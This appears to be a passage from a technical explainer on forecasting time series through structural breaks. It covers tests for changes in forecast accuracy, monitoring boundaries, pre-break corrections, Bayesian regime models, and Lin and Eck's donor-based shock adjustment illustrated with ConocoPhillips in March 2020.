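Perron and Yamamoto recommend a fixed estimation window for testing, even though a window that takes in new data usually forecasts better. Re-estimation adapts the model to the break and so hides the evidence of it. They also search over dates. One of their tests, the double sup-Wald test, works as follows:

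1. Choose a split date, estimate the model on the data before it, and compute the losses after it.
2. Search those losses for the date at which their average changes most.
3. Repeat for a range of split dates and keep the largest statistic.

The new tests were tried on monthly oil prices from 1986 to 2011, using two deliberately crude models. One forecast a constant price, and the other also used last month's price. With a fixed window, the new tests detected a change in accuracy at the 1 percent level for both models, while the original breakdown test almost never detected one. With a rolling or recursive window, the new tests did not detect a change for the model that used last month's price. That last result may be right for a forecaster's purposes, because a model that recovers after one bad month has had no lasting loss of accuracy, even if the process behind oil prices has changed.

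### Which of two models forecasts better, and when?

An average over many years can hide the fact that each of two models was better for part of the time. The fluctuation test of Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, follows their relative accuracy over time. Let $d_t$ be the squared error of the first model minus that of the second. For a rolling window of $w$ forecasts centred on date $t$, the statistic is

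$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{w}}\sum_{j=t-w/2}^{t+w/2-1} d_j,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the long-run variance of the differences. The forecaster computes $F_t$ for every possible window, plots it, and compares the largest absolute value with a critical value. The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally accurate at every date.

The critical value must account for testing many windows, and it depends on $w/P$, the share of the forecasts in each window. At the 5 percent level it is about 3.39 for a share of 0.1, 3.01 for 0.3 and 2.78 for 0.5, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

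Suppose the loss differences for 200 forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 around their mean, which is 0.8 for the first 100 forecasts and −0.8 for the rest. The overall average is zero, so a Diebold–Mariano test finds no difference in accuracy between the two models. With windows of 100, the fluctuation statistic reaches about 3.7 in the first half, above the critical value of 2.78. With windows of 20, it averages only about 1.7 in that half, and the critical value is higher. Long windows give more power to detect lasting differences, but they average short episodes together with the periods around them.

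The Diebold–Mariano test can also miss real differences in average accuracy when two models' relative accuracy varies over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, show that the test becomes too cautious under these conditions. If the models are equally accurate on average, its rate of false rejections goes to zero in large samples.

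#### Exchange rates and inflation

Rossi applies the fluctuation test to the pound-dollar forecasts from uncovered interest parity. Over the whole period, the parity forecasts had a slightly larger MSFE than a random walk's (0.0249 against 0.0245), and the difference was not significant in standard tests. The fluctuation test showed that the parity forecasts were more accurate than the random walk's in the mid-1980s but not afterwards, which supports the impression from the plotted forecasts.

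The results for annual US stock returns depended on the benchmark. None of the six predictors beat the historical average in any period, but five beat a random walk for a time. The default yield spread did so mainly in the 1950s.

Rolling tests can also assess one forecast on its own. If a forecast uses information well, its errors should average zero and be unrelated to the forecast. Rossi tested this by regressing the errors of two-quarter-ahead US inflation forecasts on a constant and the forecast. Over the full sample, the test did not reject the Federal Reserve's forecasts (p = 0.81) or the professional panel's (p = 0.80), because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The same test in rolling windows, with a critical value that allows for searching across many windows, rejected both.

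#### Large swings can hide themselves

In *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, Martins and Perron (2015) argue that the 2010 tests have low power once they allow for correlation over time in the loss differences. A lasting swing in relative accuracy makes neighbouring differences similar, and the variance estimate treats this similarity as ordinary correlation. In the example with 200 forecasts, a standard correction covering ten lags would raise $\hat\sigma$ from about 2.2 to 3.3 and lower the statistic from 3.7 to about 2.4, which is no longer significant. Martins and Perron instead apply the sup-F and UDmax tests to the average loss difference and find that they have more power.

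Rossi describes the one-time reversal test, a related alternative from the same 2010 article for a single abrupt change. It compares relative accuracy before and after each possible date in the middle 70 percent of the forecasts. The date with the largest statistic is an estimate of when the ranking changed.

None of these tests gives a prompt warning. The latest value of the fluctuation statistic is computed over a window whose midpoint lies $w/2$ periods in the past. The critical values are also meant for a test that the forecaster runs once, on a complete record.

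### Monitoring as data arrive

A forecaster who checks the model every month runs a new test every month, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. Take the mean-shift example with a known old mean and noise standard deviation, and let $e_i$ be the outcome minus the old mean. A simple way to monitor is to keep a running total of the errors since monitoring began,

$$S_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i.$$

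$S_t$ is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. If the mean has not changed, positive and negative errors tend to cancel, and $S_t$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt t$. If the mean has risen by $\delta$, $S_t$ grows by about $\delta/\sigma$ each period.

An ordinary test at the 5 percent level raises an alarm when $|S_t|$ exceeds $1.96\sqrt t$. The test is valid if it is used once, at a date chosen in advance. If the forecaster applies it after every observation and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19 percent after 10 observations, 32 percent after 50 and 37 percent after 100. The chance approaches 100 percent if monitoring never stops, because a sum of independent errors eventually crosses any fixed multiple of $\sqrt t$.

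In 1996 Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a solution for regression models. They assume a historical sample of $N$ observations in which the coefficients were stable. The null hypothesis is that the coefficients stay the same for as long as monitoring lasts. In place of a fixed critical value they use a boundary that rises fast enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm at a chosen level. For a CUSUM, a 5 percent boundary of this kind is

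$$|S_t| > \sqrt{(N+t)\left[5.99+\ln\frac{N+t}{N}\right]}.$$

The number 5.99 is $2\ln(1/0.05)$. In a regression, the forecaster re-estimates the model each period and divides each one-step forecast error by its standard deviation before adding it to the total. This makes the errors approximately uncorrelated, as the boundary requires.

The protection against false alarms makes breaks harder to detect at first. With $N=95$, the boundary after 10 observations is about 25, compared with 6.2 for the ordinary test. Like the in-sample version, a CUSUM of forecast errors can miss a change in a slope.

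### How long detection takes

Even without a search for the date, a forecaster needs time to detect a break. Suppose the forecaster knows the break date, the old mean and the noise standard deviation, and tests the average of the $m$ post-break errors once. Measure $\delta$ in noise standard deviations. The average error has a standard error of $1/\sqrt m$, so a two-sided 5 percent test with an 80 percent chance of detection requires $\delta\sqrt m = 1.96+0.84$, or

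$$m = \frac{7.85}{\delta^2}.$$

That is 8 observations for a shift of one standard deviation and 32 for a shift of half a standard deviation. If the forecaster must estimate the old mean from 95 observations, the numbers rise to 9 and 47.

Monitoring takes longer because the break date is unknown. The next table gives the approximate number of post-break observations needed for an 80 percent chance of an alarm, using the boundary above with $N=95$ and a known pre-break mean.

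| Shift in noise standard deviations | Known date, one test | Monitoring, break at the start | Monitoring, break after 100 stable observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 33 | 50 |
| 1/2 | 32 | 83 | 120 |

With monthly data, a shift of half a standard deviation could go undetected for seven to ten years. A later break takes longer to detect because the boundary has risen by then and the total still includes the noise from the stable period.

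A forecaster can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. Ewan Page proposed a different CUSUM in 1954 for quality control in factories. To detect a rise in the mean, it keeps a running total of the standardised errors, subtracting a fixed allowance from each, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. A second total detects a fall. With the common allowance of one half and an alarm threshold of 5, this procedure detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 observations on average, and a shift of half a standard deviation after about 38. But if nothing changes, it still raises a false alarm once every 465 observations on average, so at least one is almost certain over a long enough period. False alarms do more harm if the forecaster discards decades of good data after each one than if they only prompt a closer look at the model.

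#### Regimes of return predictability

The same trade-off arises when investors watch for a variable that starts to predict returns. In 2021, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne, Robert Sollis and Robert Taylor published a method for monitoring whether economic variables and technical trading signals predict the US equity premium one month ahead. Each month, the investor runs an ordinary slope test on a short window of recent data and compares the test statistic with those from an earlier training period.

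A longer training period makes false alarms less likely. Suppose an investor has 360 statistics from the training period, plans to monitor for 40 months, and will raise an alarm if a new statistic exceeds all 360. If nothing changes, the largest of the 400 statistics is about equally likely to fall at any point, so the chance that it falls in the last 40 and causes a false alarm is about 10 percent. This comparison accounts for the predictor's persistence if the training period is typical of the months that follow.

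Harvey and his coauthors found that the equity premium had been predictable in temporary episodes, and that investors could have detected these in real time. A power calculation suggests that real-time detection works only for unusually strong episodes. If the episode's starting date is known and the predictor's slope was zero before it, a predictor that explains 2 percent of the variance of monthly returns needs about 385 months of data for an 80 percent chance of detection. To have the same chance within three years, it would have to explain about 18 percent. An investor who waits for detection will therefore tend to act on episodes in which the predictor looked stronger than it was, and will miss part of each one.

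#### At the moment of the shock

Every procedure here relies on outcomes generated after the break, so even a lower boundary or a better test cannot help the analyst in the earlier example, who already knows about the company's terrible news and has to adjust the forecast before the market opens.

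## What can be known before any post-break observation

A forecaster can add a correction to the baseline forecast before observing any post-break outcome. Whether the correction improves accuracy depends on information from outside the target's own history, as a simple example with two possible breaks shows.

### Two futures with the same past

Suppose a series has varied around a mean of 10 with a noise variance of 1, and the forecaster knows both values exactly. A shock then moves the mean to either 12 or 8, and the forecaster doesn't know which. The pre-break data are identical in the two cases, so any method that uses only these data must produce the same forecast in both.

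Without a correction, the forecast is 10 and the MSFE is $1+2^2=5$ whichever way the mean moves. Adding a correction $a$ changes the MSFE by

$$a^2-4a \ \text{ if the mean rises}, \qquad a^2+4a \ \text{ if it falls}.$$

A correction of 1 lowers the MSFE by 3 if the mean rises and raises it by 5 if the mean falls. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, a correction of $a$ raises the MSFE by $a^2$ on average, so the best choice is no correction. Making no correction also minimizes the worst-case MSFE, because any correction pushes the MSFE above 5 in one of the two cases. A correction of 1 lowers the MSFE on average only if the probability of a rise exceeds 62.5 percent.

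Reweighting the target's past observations doesn't help, because they all come from before the break. An average of only the last ten still estimates the old mean of 10, and its sampling noise raises the MSFE from 5 to 5.1. A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem either, because it is fitted to the same pre-break data.

Reweighting past observations can improve the forecast only under an assumption that links the past to the future. For example, if the series had averaged 12 in an earlier period with similar conditions, a forecaster could give that period more weight. Whether this helped would depend on those conditions having the same effect again, which the forecaster cannot check before the next outcome.

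The argument also applies to slopes. If a slope may rise or fall by 0.5 and the predictor's latest value is 4, the right forecast may rise or fall by 2.

### What a correction must get right

Outside information can make some shifts more likely than others. Let $\delta$ again be the shift in the mean, and suppose that, given everything the forecaster knows, it has an expected value of $d$ and a variance of $v$. With a correction $a$, the MSFE is

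$$\sigma^2+v+(d-a)^2.$$

Without one it is $\sigma^2+v+d^2$, so the correction lowers the MSFE by

$$d^2-(d-a)^2=a(2d-a).$$

The correction therefore helps only if it has the same sign as $d$ and is less than twice as large. For $d=2$:

| Correction | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in MSFE | −5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −5 |

The best correction is $d$, but a correction of $0.5d$ or $1.5d$ still achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

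The variance $v$ doesn't appear in the rule, so a forecaster can be very unsure about the shift and still improve the forecast on average. However, the correction will then often make the forecast worse. If $\delta$ is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a correction of 1 lowers the MSFE by 1 on average but moves the forecast further from the new mean about 40 percent of the time.

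In practice, the forecaster has to estimate $d$. If the estimate is unbiased with an error variance of $s^2$, correcting the forecast by the full estimate lowers the MSFE by $d^2-s^2$ on average, so the correction raises the MSFE if $s>|d|$. Applying only part of the estimate is safer. With $d=1$ and $s=1$, applying all of it leaves the MSFE unchanged, while applying half lowers the MSFE by 0.5. The best fraction is $d^2/(d^2+s^2)$, which the forecaster can only guess because $d$ is unknown.

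### When only the interval should change

If $d$ is zero, the point forecast should stay at the baseline, but the forecast interval should widen. In the example with shifts of +2 or −2, the old 95 percent interval of $10\pm1.96$ would contain the next outcome only about 48 percent of the time. An interval of $10\pm3.64$ would restore 95 percent coverage.

If the break has only a 10 percent chance of happening, the old interval covers the outcome about 90 percent of the time, and $10\pm2.4$ is wide enough. The forecaster still needs outside information about how large the shift could be. If a break is certain and the shift could be 4 in either direction, the interval has to be $10\pm5.64$.

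Keeping the point forecast unchanged minimises squared error, but people may want to act differently when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. For example, a hospital for which having too few beds is worse than having too many should plan for more patients than the average forecast, and for even more when uncertainty rises.

### Occurrence, sign, size and duration

News of a shock may leave a lot unknown about its effect. Each further piece of information justifies a different change to the forecast.

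| What the forecaster learns | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| A shock has occurred | A wider interval |
| The likely sign of its effect | A cautious correction in that direction |
| The average size of its effect | A correction of about that size |
| How long the effect will last | Corrections at longer horizons |

Knowing only the sign of the expected shift doesn't guarantee that a particular correction will help, because the expected shift may be less than half the size of the correction. If the forecaster also knows a lower limit on its size, they can choose a correction that is sure to lower the MSFE. For example, if the expected shift is at least +1, a correction of +1 lowers the MSFE by at least 1.

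A shock's duration affects the forecasts from the second period onwards. In the earlier autoregression with a slope of 0.5, a one-period shock of 8 had effects of 8, 4 and 2, whereas a permanent rise of 8 in the intercept has effects of 8, 12 and 14 over the same three periods. The best one-step correction is 8 in both cases, so even the first post-shock outcome won't distinguish them. If the two cases are equally likely, the best corrections for the second and third periods are also 8, but the actual shift in the mean will be 4 larger or smaller than that in the second period and 6 larger or smaller in the third.

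### Kinds of unpredictability

Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, distinguish three reasons an outcome may be unpredictable. The Oxford Martin School illustrates them with dice.

Intrinsic unpredictability, the noise in a forecasting model, is ordinary randomness with known probabilities. Three sixes in a row should come up on average once in 216 tries, and knowing the previous rolls of a die doesn't help predict them.

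Instance unpredictability concerns rare, extreme outcomes. The chance of rolling ten sixes in a row is about one in 60 million, but nobody can say when it will happen. In economic data, the size of the extreme outcome is also unknown.

Extrinsic unpredictability arises when probabilities change unexpectedly, as when a cheat uses a hidden magnet to make a die more likely to land on six. An unforeseen location shift is another example.

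A forecaster may know how often extreme events happen without knowing when the next one will happen. Hendry and Mizon cite Robert Barro's count of 84 episodes in which consumption per person fell by more than 10 percent, across 21 countries and about 150 years, or roughly one per country every 37 years. Wars caused most of these declines, which became much less frequent after the Second World War.

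A forecaster can distinguish an extreme draw from a location shift once more outcomes arrive. For any distribution with finite variance, the probability that two independent draws in a row are both at least ten standard deviations from the mean is at most one in 10,000. After a large location shift, outcomes that far from the old mean are to be expected. Before the first post-break outcome, the forecaster doesn't have this evidence.

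Hendry and Mizon also show that missing information about a shift biases forecasts. A forecaster who lacks some relevant information makes less accurate forecasts, but they are still right on average as long as the distribution stays the same. If it shifts, the forecaster is still averaging over the old distribution, so the forecasts become biased. More data on the usual predictors won't remove this bias unless those data also help to predict the shift.

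### Conditions for forecasting a break

In their 2011 chapter, Castle and colleagues set out six conditions for forecasting a break successfully:

1. The break is predictable, which requires causes that precede it.
2. There is information relevant to predicting it.
3. The forecaster has this information at the forecast origin.
4. The forecasting model uses it.
5. The forecaster has a workable method for choosing the model.
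6. The forecasts are accurate enough to be useful and come with a reliable measure of their uncertainty.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 illustrates these conditions. Nobody had the information to predict the undersea earthquake that caused it, although later research showed that the stress in the region was measurable. Once the earthquake had happened, a warning system like the one in the Pacific could have forecast when and where the waves would arrive, but the Indian Ocean had none.

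Forecasting the waves after an earthquake resembles forecasting sales after a brand crisis. In both cases, the shock has already happened, and the forecaster has to work out its effect before it reaches the target. Physics describes how a wave travels, but economists rarely have an equally reliable account of how a shock produces its effect.

The financial crisis of 2007–09 was harder to predict. Castle and colleagues point out that some causes, such as subprime loans and high leverage, existed beforehand and may have been visible. Large loans that banks kept off their balance sheets came to light only later. Other causes were policy decisions that could have been different, such as letting Lehman Brothers fail after arranging a merger for Bear Stearns.

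#### Normal forces and break drivers

Castle and colleagues distinguish the "normal forces" that a forecasting model usually includes from the "break drivers" that change how the model works. In the UK money-demand example, the normal forces were incomes, prices and interest rates, and the break driver was the law that allowed interest on checking accounts.

A break can result from an abrupt change in the variable that drives it, which the forecaster has to predict or observe early enough to use. It can also result from an ordinary movement that crosses a threshold. If a bank's net worth is less than 5 percent of its assets, a 5 percent fall in the value of those assets makes it insolvent. Castle and colleagues suggest Lehman Brothers as a possible example. Someone who knows the balance sheet can see that a moderate fall would cause a drastic change, even if the bank has never come close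 to failing.

These conditions are hard to meet. Castle and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "positive and clear-cut" economic example of forecasting a break before it occurs. Threshold models had a mostly uninspiring forecasting record at the time, though some studies reported better results.

A successful warning can also look like a wrong forecast, because people who trust it may prevent the crisis it predicted. Castle and colleagues compare this to repairing a car's brakes and then stopping safely in an emergency, when nobody would complain that the predicted accident didn't happen.

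### A history of earlier breaks

If a series has broken before, those breaks may show how often new ones occur and how large they tend to be. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, build this idea into a Bayesian model, which combines prior beliefs with data. They call the period between two breaks a regime. The method works as follows:

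1. Divide the record into regimes, each with its own intercept, slope and noise variance.
2. Assume that each regime's parameters are random draws from a common distribution. Estimate the average and spread of this distribution from all the regimes.
3. Use the lengths of the regimes to estimate the chance that the current one ends in any given month.
4. Simulate many possible futures. In each, keep the current parameters until a simulated break occurs, then draw new ones from the common distribution.
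5. Average the simulated outcomes to get the point forecast, and use their spread for the interval.
6. Repeat the exercise for different numbers of past breaks, and weight the results by how well the data support each number.

The assumption in step 2 lets the forecaster use past regimes to predict the next one. Suppose a series has averaged 3, 5, 4 and 8 in four regimes and is now in the one with a mean of 8. The average over all four is 5, so the expected shift after a break is −3. The best correction to the forecast is −3 if the forecaster knows that a break has just occurred, and −0.3 if there is only a 10 percent chance of one.

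#### Treasury-bill rates

The 2004 working-paper version applies the method to monthly interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills from 1947 to 1997. The best-supported model was an autoregression with six breaks, in 1957, 1960, 1966, 1979, 1982 and 1989. The noise variance ranged from 0.016 in the 1960–66 regime to 2.5 in the 1979–82 regime.

Six breaks in about 600 months suggest that the chance of a break is roughly 1 percent per month. At that rate, the chance of at least one new break is 11 percent within a year and 45 percent within five years. The possibility of a break therefore affects long-range forecasts more than short-range ones.

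Pesaran and his coauthors made forecasts from December 1997 for each of the next 60 months and compared them with several alternatives:

| Forecasting method | Root MSFE, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Model that allows future breaks | 1.37 |
| Same model, assuming no new break | 1.58 |
| Last five years of data only | 2.00 |
| All data, with more weight on recent months | 2.04 |
| All data, equally weighted | 2.06 |

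Allowing for new breaks also made the forecast ranges more realistic. Outcomes should fall outside a 90 percent range about 10 percent of the time. They did so in 18 percent of months with the model that allowed new breaks and in 35 percent with the model that did not. In 2001 and 2002, after interest rates had fallen sharply, the figures were zero and 67 percent, respectively.

These 60 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be, because they all start from the same month and most of the difference comes from the same fall in rates. The average coefficients across regimes imply a long-run interest rate of about 3.4 percent, while those of the latest regime imply about 4.2 percent. Allowing for a break therefore lowered the forecasts, and rates happened to fall. If rates had risen, the same adjustment could have made the forecasts worse.

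The common distribution also depends heavily on the prior. The estimated slopes in the seven regimes ranged only from 0.89 to 1.01, yet the model's estimate of the standard deviation of slopes across regimes is about 0.45. Most of that spread comes from the prior, because seven regimes provide little information. Nearly half of the slopes drawn from such a distribution would exceed one, and a slope above one makes simulated interest rates grow without limit. Ruling out such slopes barely changed the root MSFE.

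#### Different links between regimes

*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) compares this approach with one based on work by Gary Koop and Simon Potter that centres the new coefficients on those of the latest regime. In the example with means of 3, 5, 4 and 8, the expected shift would be zero instead of −3, so the forecaster would widen the interval but keep the point forecast unchanged. Four regimes provide almost no evidence about which assumption is right.

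If the regimes have nothing in common, pre-break data cannot help estimate the new coefficients, so the prior alone determines the forecast after a break. Bauwens and colleagues warn that a vague prior could then produce extreme and unreasonable results.

They tested these and other models on 60 macroeconomic series between 1959 and 2011. No method was best for every series, and simple forecasts from a rolling window sometimes won. Models with breaks tended to have a lower root MSFE, but models without them often did better when the researchers judged the whole forecast distribution. This may be because allowing for breaks makes the distribution too wide when none occurs.

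These routine forecasts were made without knowing whether a break was coming. A forecaster who knows that a particular shock has occurred can set the chance of a break close to one, but still needs to know whether past breaks had similar causes. The 2004 paper suggests letting the chance of a break depend on observed variables, such as signs of an oil-price shock. That would help predict when a break will happen, but the new parameters would still come from a distribution that mixes breaks of every kind.

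### Economic theory and the Lucas critique

Economic theory can sometimes predict how a relation will change after a new policy. Robert Lucas warned that a new policy can change the behaviour behind a model's coefficients (the Lucas critique). His argument also suggests that economists can model how people form expectations and work out what the new coefficients should be.

For example, suppose wage growth rises one for one with the inflation workers expect next year, both measured relative to their normal levels. Under the old policy, 80 percent of any excess inflation lasts another year. Workers therefore expect 0.8 times current inflation, so a regression of wage growth on current inflation has a slope of 0.8.

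The central bank then adopts a tougher policy under which only 30 percent of excess inflation lasts another year. If workers understand and believe this, the slope falls to 0.3. With inflation 4 points above normal, the forecast of wage growth falls from 3.2 points above normal to 1.2. The forecaster can make this correction of −2 points before seeing any wage data from the new regime.

The correction depends on the policy working as announced, on workers believing it, and on wages still following expected inflation one for one. It lowers the MSFE by 4 if workers believe the announcement and raises it by 4 if they don't, because the slope then stays at 0.8. The full correction therefore lowers the expected MSFE only if the probability that they believe it is above 50 percent. At 75 percent, the best correction is −1.5.

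The record of theory-based models is not especially encouraging. Giacomini and Rossi, for instance, found little evidence that the best-known theory-based model was more stable than other models. Hendry and Mizon add that unanticipated breaks pose the same problem for households and firms as for economists, so theories of how people plan ahead can also go wrong.

### Market prices, surveys and early data

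Market prices and surveys can combine what many people know about a shock. In a prediction market, people bet on whether an event will happen, and the odds give a rough estimate of its probability. The forecaster must still estimate the event's effect. If the odds imply a 30 percent chance of a tax rise that would cut sales by 10 percent, the expected change in sales is −3 percent.

Castle and colleagues doubt that these markets predict breaks well. Participants seem to assume, as most economic forecasters do, that no location shift is coming. The odds can also change drastically at the last moment, for example after an overtime goal in a soccer match.

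Prices in financial markets also include compensation for risk. Suppose a futures price falls by 3, of which 2 reflects a lower expected price and 1 reflects greater fear of losses. A forecaster who lowers the forecast by the full 3 reduces the MSFE by 3, whereas a correction of 2 would reduce it by 4. If the risk compensation accounted for more than half of the fall, correcting by the full amount would raise the MSFE.

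Implied volatility, a measure of expected price swings that traders derive from option prices, has a similar problem. Lundquist and Eck cite evidence that it is a biased estimate of actual volatility and say the bias grows in crises. Someone forecasting after the market has closed also has no post-shock option prices.

Surveys work well when respondents know what is about to change. For example, professional forecasters revised their interest-rate forecasts after the Federal Reserve's 2011 announcement. But Castle and colleagues note that surveys take time to conduct and are rarely available far enough ahead of a break. They consider surveys more useful once a break is under way.

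Other data may reflect a shock's effect before any post-break observation of the target series is available. Official statistics often appear weeks after the period they describe, while figures on road traffic, energy use or internet searches can be available sooner. Castle and colleagues cite work by Jurgen Doornik in which Google search data markedly improved forecasts of swine flu cases. Such data help only if their relation to the target has stayed the same. That relation may change if, for example, news coverage leads more people to search for flu.

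### Expert judgement and comparable episodes

Lundquist and Eck describe two kinds of intercept correction: automated corrections, which apply a rule to past errors, and discretionary ones, which rely on the forecaster's judgment about the effect of future events. An automated correction based on the target's recent errors cannot account for a new shock until a post-break error has been observed, but a discretionary correction can do so earlier if the forecaster knows enough about the shock's likely effect.

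A record of earlier judgements can show whether an expert's corrections tend to help. Let $a_i$ be a past correction and $e_i$ the error of the baseline forecast without it. The corrections lowered the total squared error if

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i e_i}{\sum_i a_i^2}>\frac12.$$

This ratio is the slope from regressing the errors on the corrections without an intercept. It is also the fraction of each correction that would have minimized the total squared error. Suppose an expert made corrections of 2, −1 and 3, and the baseline errors were 1.5, 0.5 and 2. The ratio is 0.61, and the corrections reduced the total squared error from 6.5 to 3.5, even though the second had the wrong sign. Applying 61 percent of each correction would have reduced it to about 1.3.

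Three cases are far too few to establish an expert's skill, and corrections made in ordinary times may be a poor guide to how the same expert handles a rare shock. The expert's reasons also matter, because an estimate based on how customers reacted to similar product recalls is easier to check than a general feeling that sales will fall.

Comparable episodes can indicate the likely sign and average size of the shock effect. They can be limited to shocks with a similar cause, unlike a history of all the target's breaks, and they may come from other series. Lundquist and Eck assume that the effects of similar news events come from a common distribution, once the forecaster accounts for observable differences between the events. Wang and Eck explain that the resulting adjustment estimates the average effect rather than the exact effect on the target. The forecaster should therefore still widen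 the interval to reflect how much effects vary between episodes.

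## Estimating the shock from other series that had one

Lin and Eck turned the idea of learning from comparable episodes into a procedure. The forecaster estimates how far each past shock moved its own series, averages these effects, and adds the average to the baseline forecast.

### The procedure

Lin and Eck model each series as an autoregression with an extra term for the shock:

$$y_{i,t} = c_i + \phi_i\,y_{i,t-1} + \theta_i\,x_{i,t} + \alpha_i D_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

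Here $x_{i,t}$ is any other predictor, and $D_{i,t}$ equals 1 in the first period after the shock and 0 in every other period. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is the shock effect. Series 1 is the target and the others are donors. The forecaster then takes four steps:

1. Choose donors that had a similar shock and whose next outcome is on record.
2. Fit the equation to each donor by least squares to get its estimated effect $\hat\alpha_i$.
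3. Fit the equation without the shock term to the target's pre-shock data, and compute the baseline forecast.
4. Average the donors' effects with weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and add the result $\hat\alpha=\sum_i w_i\hat\alpha_i$ to the baseline forecast.

Because the shock term affects only one period, $\hat\alpha_i$ is the donor's forecast error in that period. If a model fitted to the donor's other observations predicts a price of 50 dollars and the price is actually 44, the estimated effect is −6 dollars. The estimate includes that period's ordinary noise, which a longer donor series cannot remove.

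Lin and Eck assume that the shock effects, including the target's, come from a common distribution with mean $\mu_\alpha$ and standard deviation $\sigma_\alpha$. The donors must be independent of the target but may depend on one another.

### Three sets of weights

Suppose one donor has an estimated effect of −4 with a standard error of 1, and another has an effect of −8 with a standard error of 2. Lin and Eck consider three ways to average them:

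- Equal weights give −6.
- Inverse-variance weights are proportional to one over the squared standard error. Here they are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives −4.8.
- Similarity weights make the donors' average characteristics as close as possible to the target's. If an index of market volatility is 35 for the target, 30 for the first donor and 50 for the second, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, which gives −5.

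Inverse-variance weights account only for estimation error. If the true effects also vary across donors with a standard deviation of 4, the two estimates vary around the common mean with variances of 17 and 20, so the second donor should get nearly the same weight as the first.

Similarity weights work well if the shock effect depends roughly linearly on the characteristics, because matching the target's characteristics then also matches its expected effect. But the weights cannot be negative, so they cannot match a target outside the donors' range. If the target's volatility index were 60, the best match would put all the weight on the second donor and still leave a gap of 10. With more donors than characteristics, many sets of weights may match equally well but give different adjustments.

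The forecaster must also know the target's characteristics in time to make the forecast. Lin and Eck's formula uses the values of these characteristics in the first period after the shock, and the forecaster may have to predict those values. Wang and Eck's R package, postshock, uses values up to the last period before the shock.

#### Synthetic control and forecast combination

Lin and Eck adapted the similarity weights from synthetic control, a method for estimating a policy's effect after its outcomes have been observed. Alberto Abadie and two coauthors used the method in 2010 to study a tobacco-control program that California adopted in 1988. They averaged cigarette sales in states without such a program to estimate what California's sales would have been without it, then compared that estimate with actual sales.

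Those donors had not had the shock, and California's outcome was available. In Lin and Eck's method, every donor has had a shock, the target's outcome is missing, and the weights apply to the donors' shock effects instead of their outcomes.

The method uses the donors only to estimate the shock's effect, which the baseline forecast lacks, whereas forecast combination averages complete forecasts of the target.

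### When the adjustment lowers the MSFE

Without an adjustment, the forecast error is $\alpha_1+e$, where $e$ is the error that the baseline forecast would have made if there had been no shock. With an adjustment, it is $\alpha_1-\hat\alpha+e$. If $e$ averages zero and is unrelated to the shock effects, the adjustment lowers the MSFE by

$$E[\alpha_1^2]-E[(\alpha_1-\hat\alpha)^2].$$

Let $\mu_1$ be the target's expected effect and $b=E[\hat\alpha]-\mu_1$ the bias of the adjustment. Because the donors are independent of the target,

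$$E[\alpha_1^2]=\mu_1^2+\sigma_\alpha^2, \qquad E[(\alpha_1-\hat\alpha)^2]=\sigma_\alpha^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)+b^2.$$

The reduction in MSFE is therefore

$$\mu_1^2-\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)-b^2.$$

The adjustment helps on average if its variance plus its squared bias is less than the squared mean effect. This extends the earlier rule that an unbiased correction lowers the MSFE by $d^2-s^2$.

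As in that rule, the unpredictable part of the target's own effect cancels out. But the donors' effects also vary, which makes the adjustment itself less precise. With equal weights and $n$ independent donors,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i s_i^2+\frac{\sigma_\alpha^2}{n},$$

where $s_i^2$ is the variance of the estimation error for donor $i$.

Lin and Eck's 2020 preprint prints the last term as $\sigma_\alpha^2/n^2$. It should be $\sigma_\alpha^2/n$, because their general formula contains $\sigma_\alpha^2\sum_i w_i^2$, and the sum is $1/n$ when each of the $n$ weights is $1/n$. The misprint makes adjusting look safer than it is. With five donors, a mean effect of 2, a standard deviation of 6 and no estimation error, the correct variance is 7.2. This exceeds the squared mean of 4, so the adjustment raises the MSFE by 3.2. The printed formula gives a variance of 1.44, which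 would mean that the adjustment lowers the MSFE by 2.56.

Adding donors lowers the variance but doesn't remove bias. A forecaster who searches price charts for dramatic days will find the shocks with large effects and overlook similar news that hardly moved the price. The average effect will then be too large. If the average is more than twice the target's expected effect, the adjustment makes the forecast worse, however many donors there are. Choosing donors by the cause of the shock, before looking at its effect, reduces this risk.

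### ConocoPhillips in March 2020

Lin and Eck tried the method on the share price of ConocoPhillips, a large American oil and gas company. On the weekend of March 7–8, 2020, Russia and the oil exporters' group OPEC began a price war, and several US states declared emergencies over the coronavirus. Lin and Eck forecast Monday's share price from data that ended on Friday, using five earlier shocks to the same company's shares as donors.

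| Donor | Estimated effect, dollars | Similarity weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of Bear Stearns, March 2008 | −0.922 | 0 |
| Government takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, September 2008 | −7.063 | 0 |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | −5.777 | 0 |
| Closing of Washington Mutual, September 2008 | −6.395 | 0.273 |
| Oil-supply shock linked to OPEC, November 2014 | −4.207 | 0.727 |

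The average effect is −4.87 dollars. Without an adjustment, the forecast missed Monday's price by 9.87 dollars. The adjusted forecasts missed by 5.32 dollars with equal weights, 5.81 with inverse-variance weights, and 5.39 with similarity weights.

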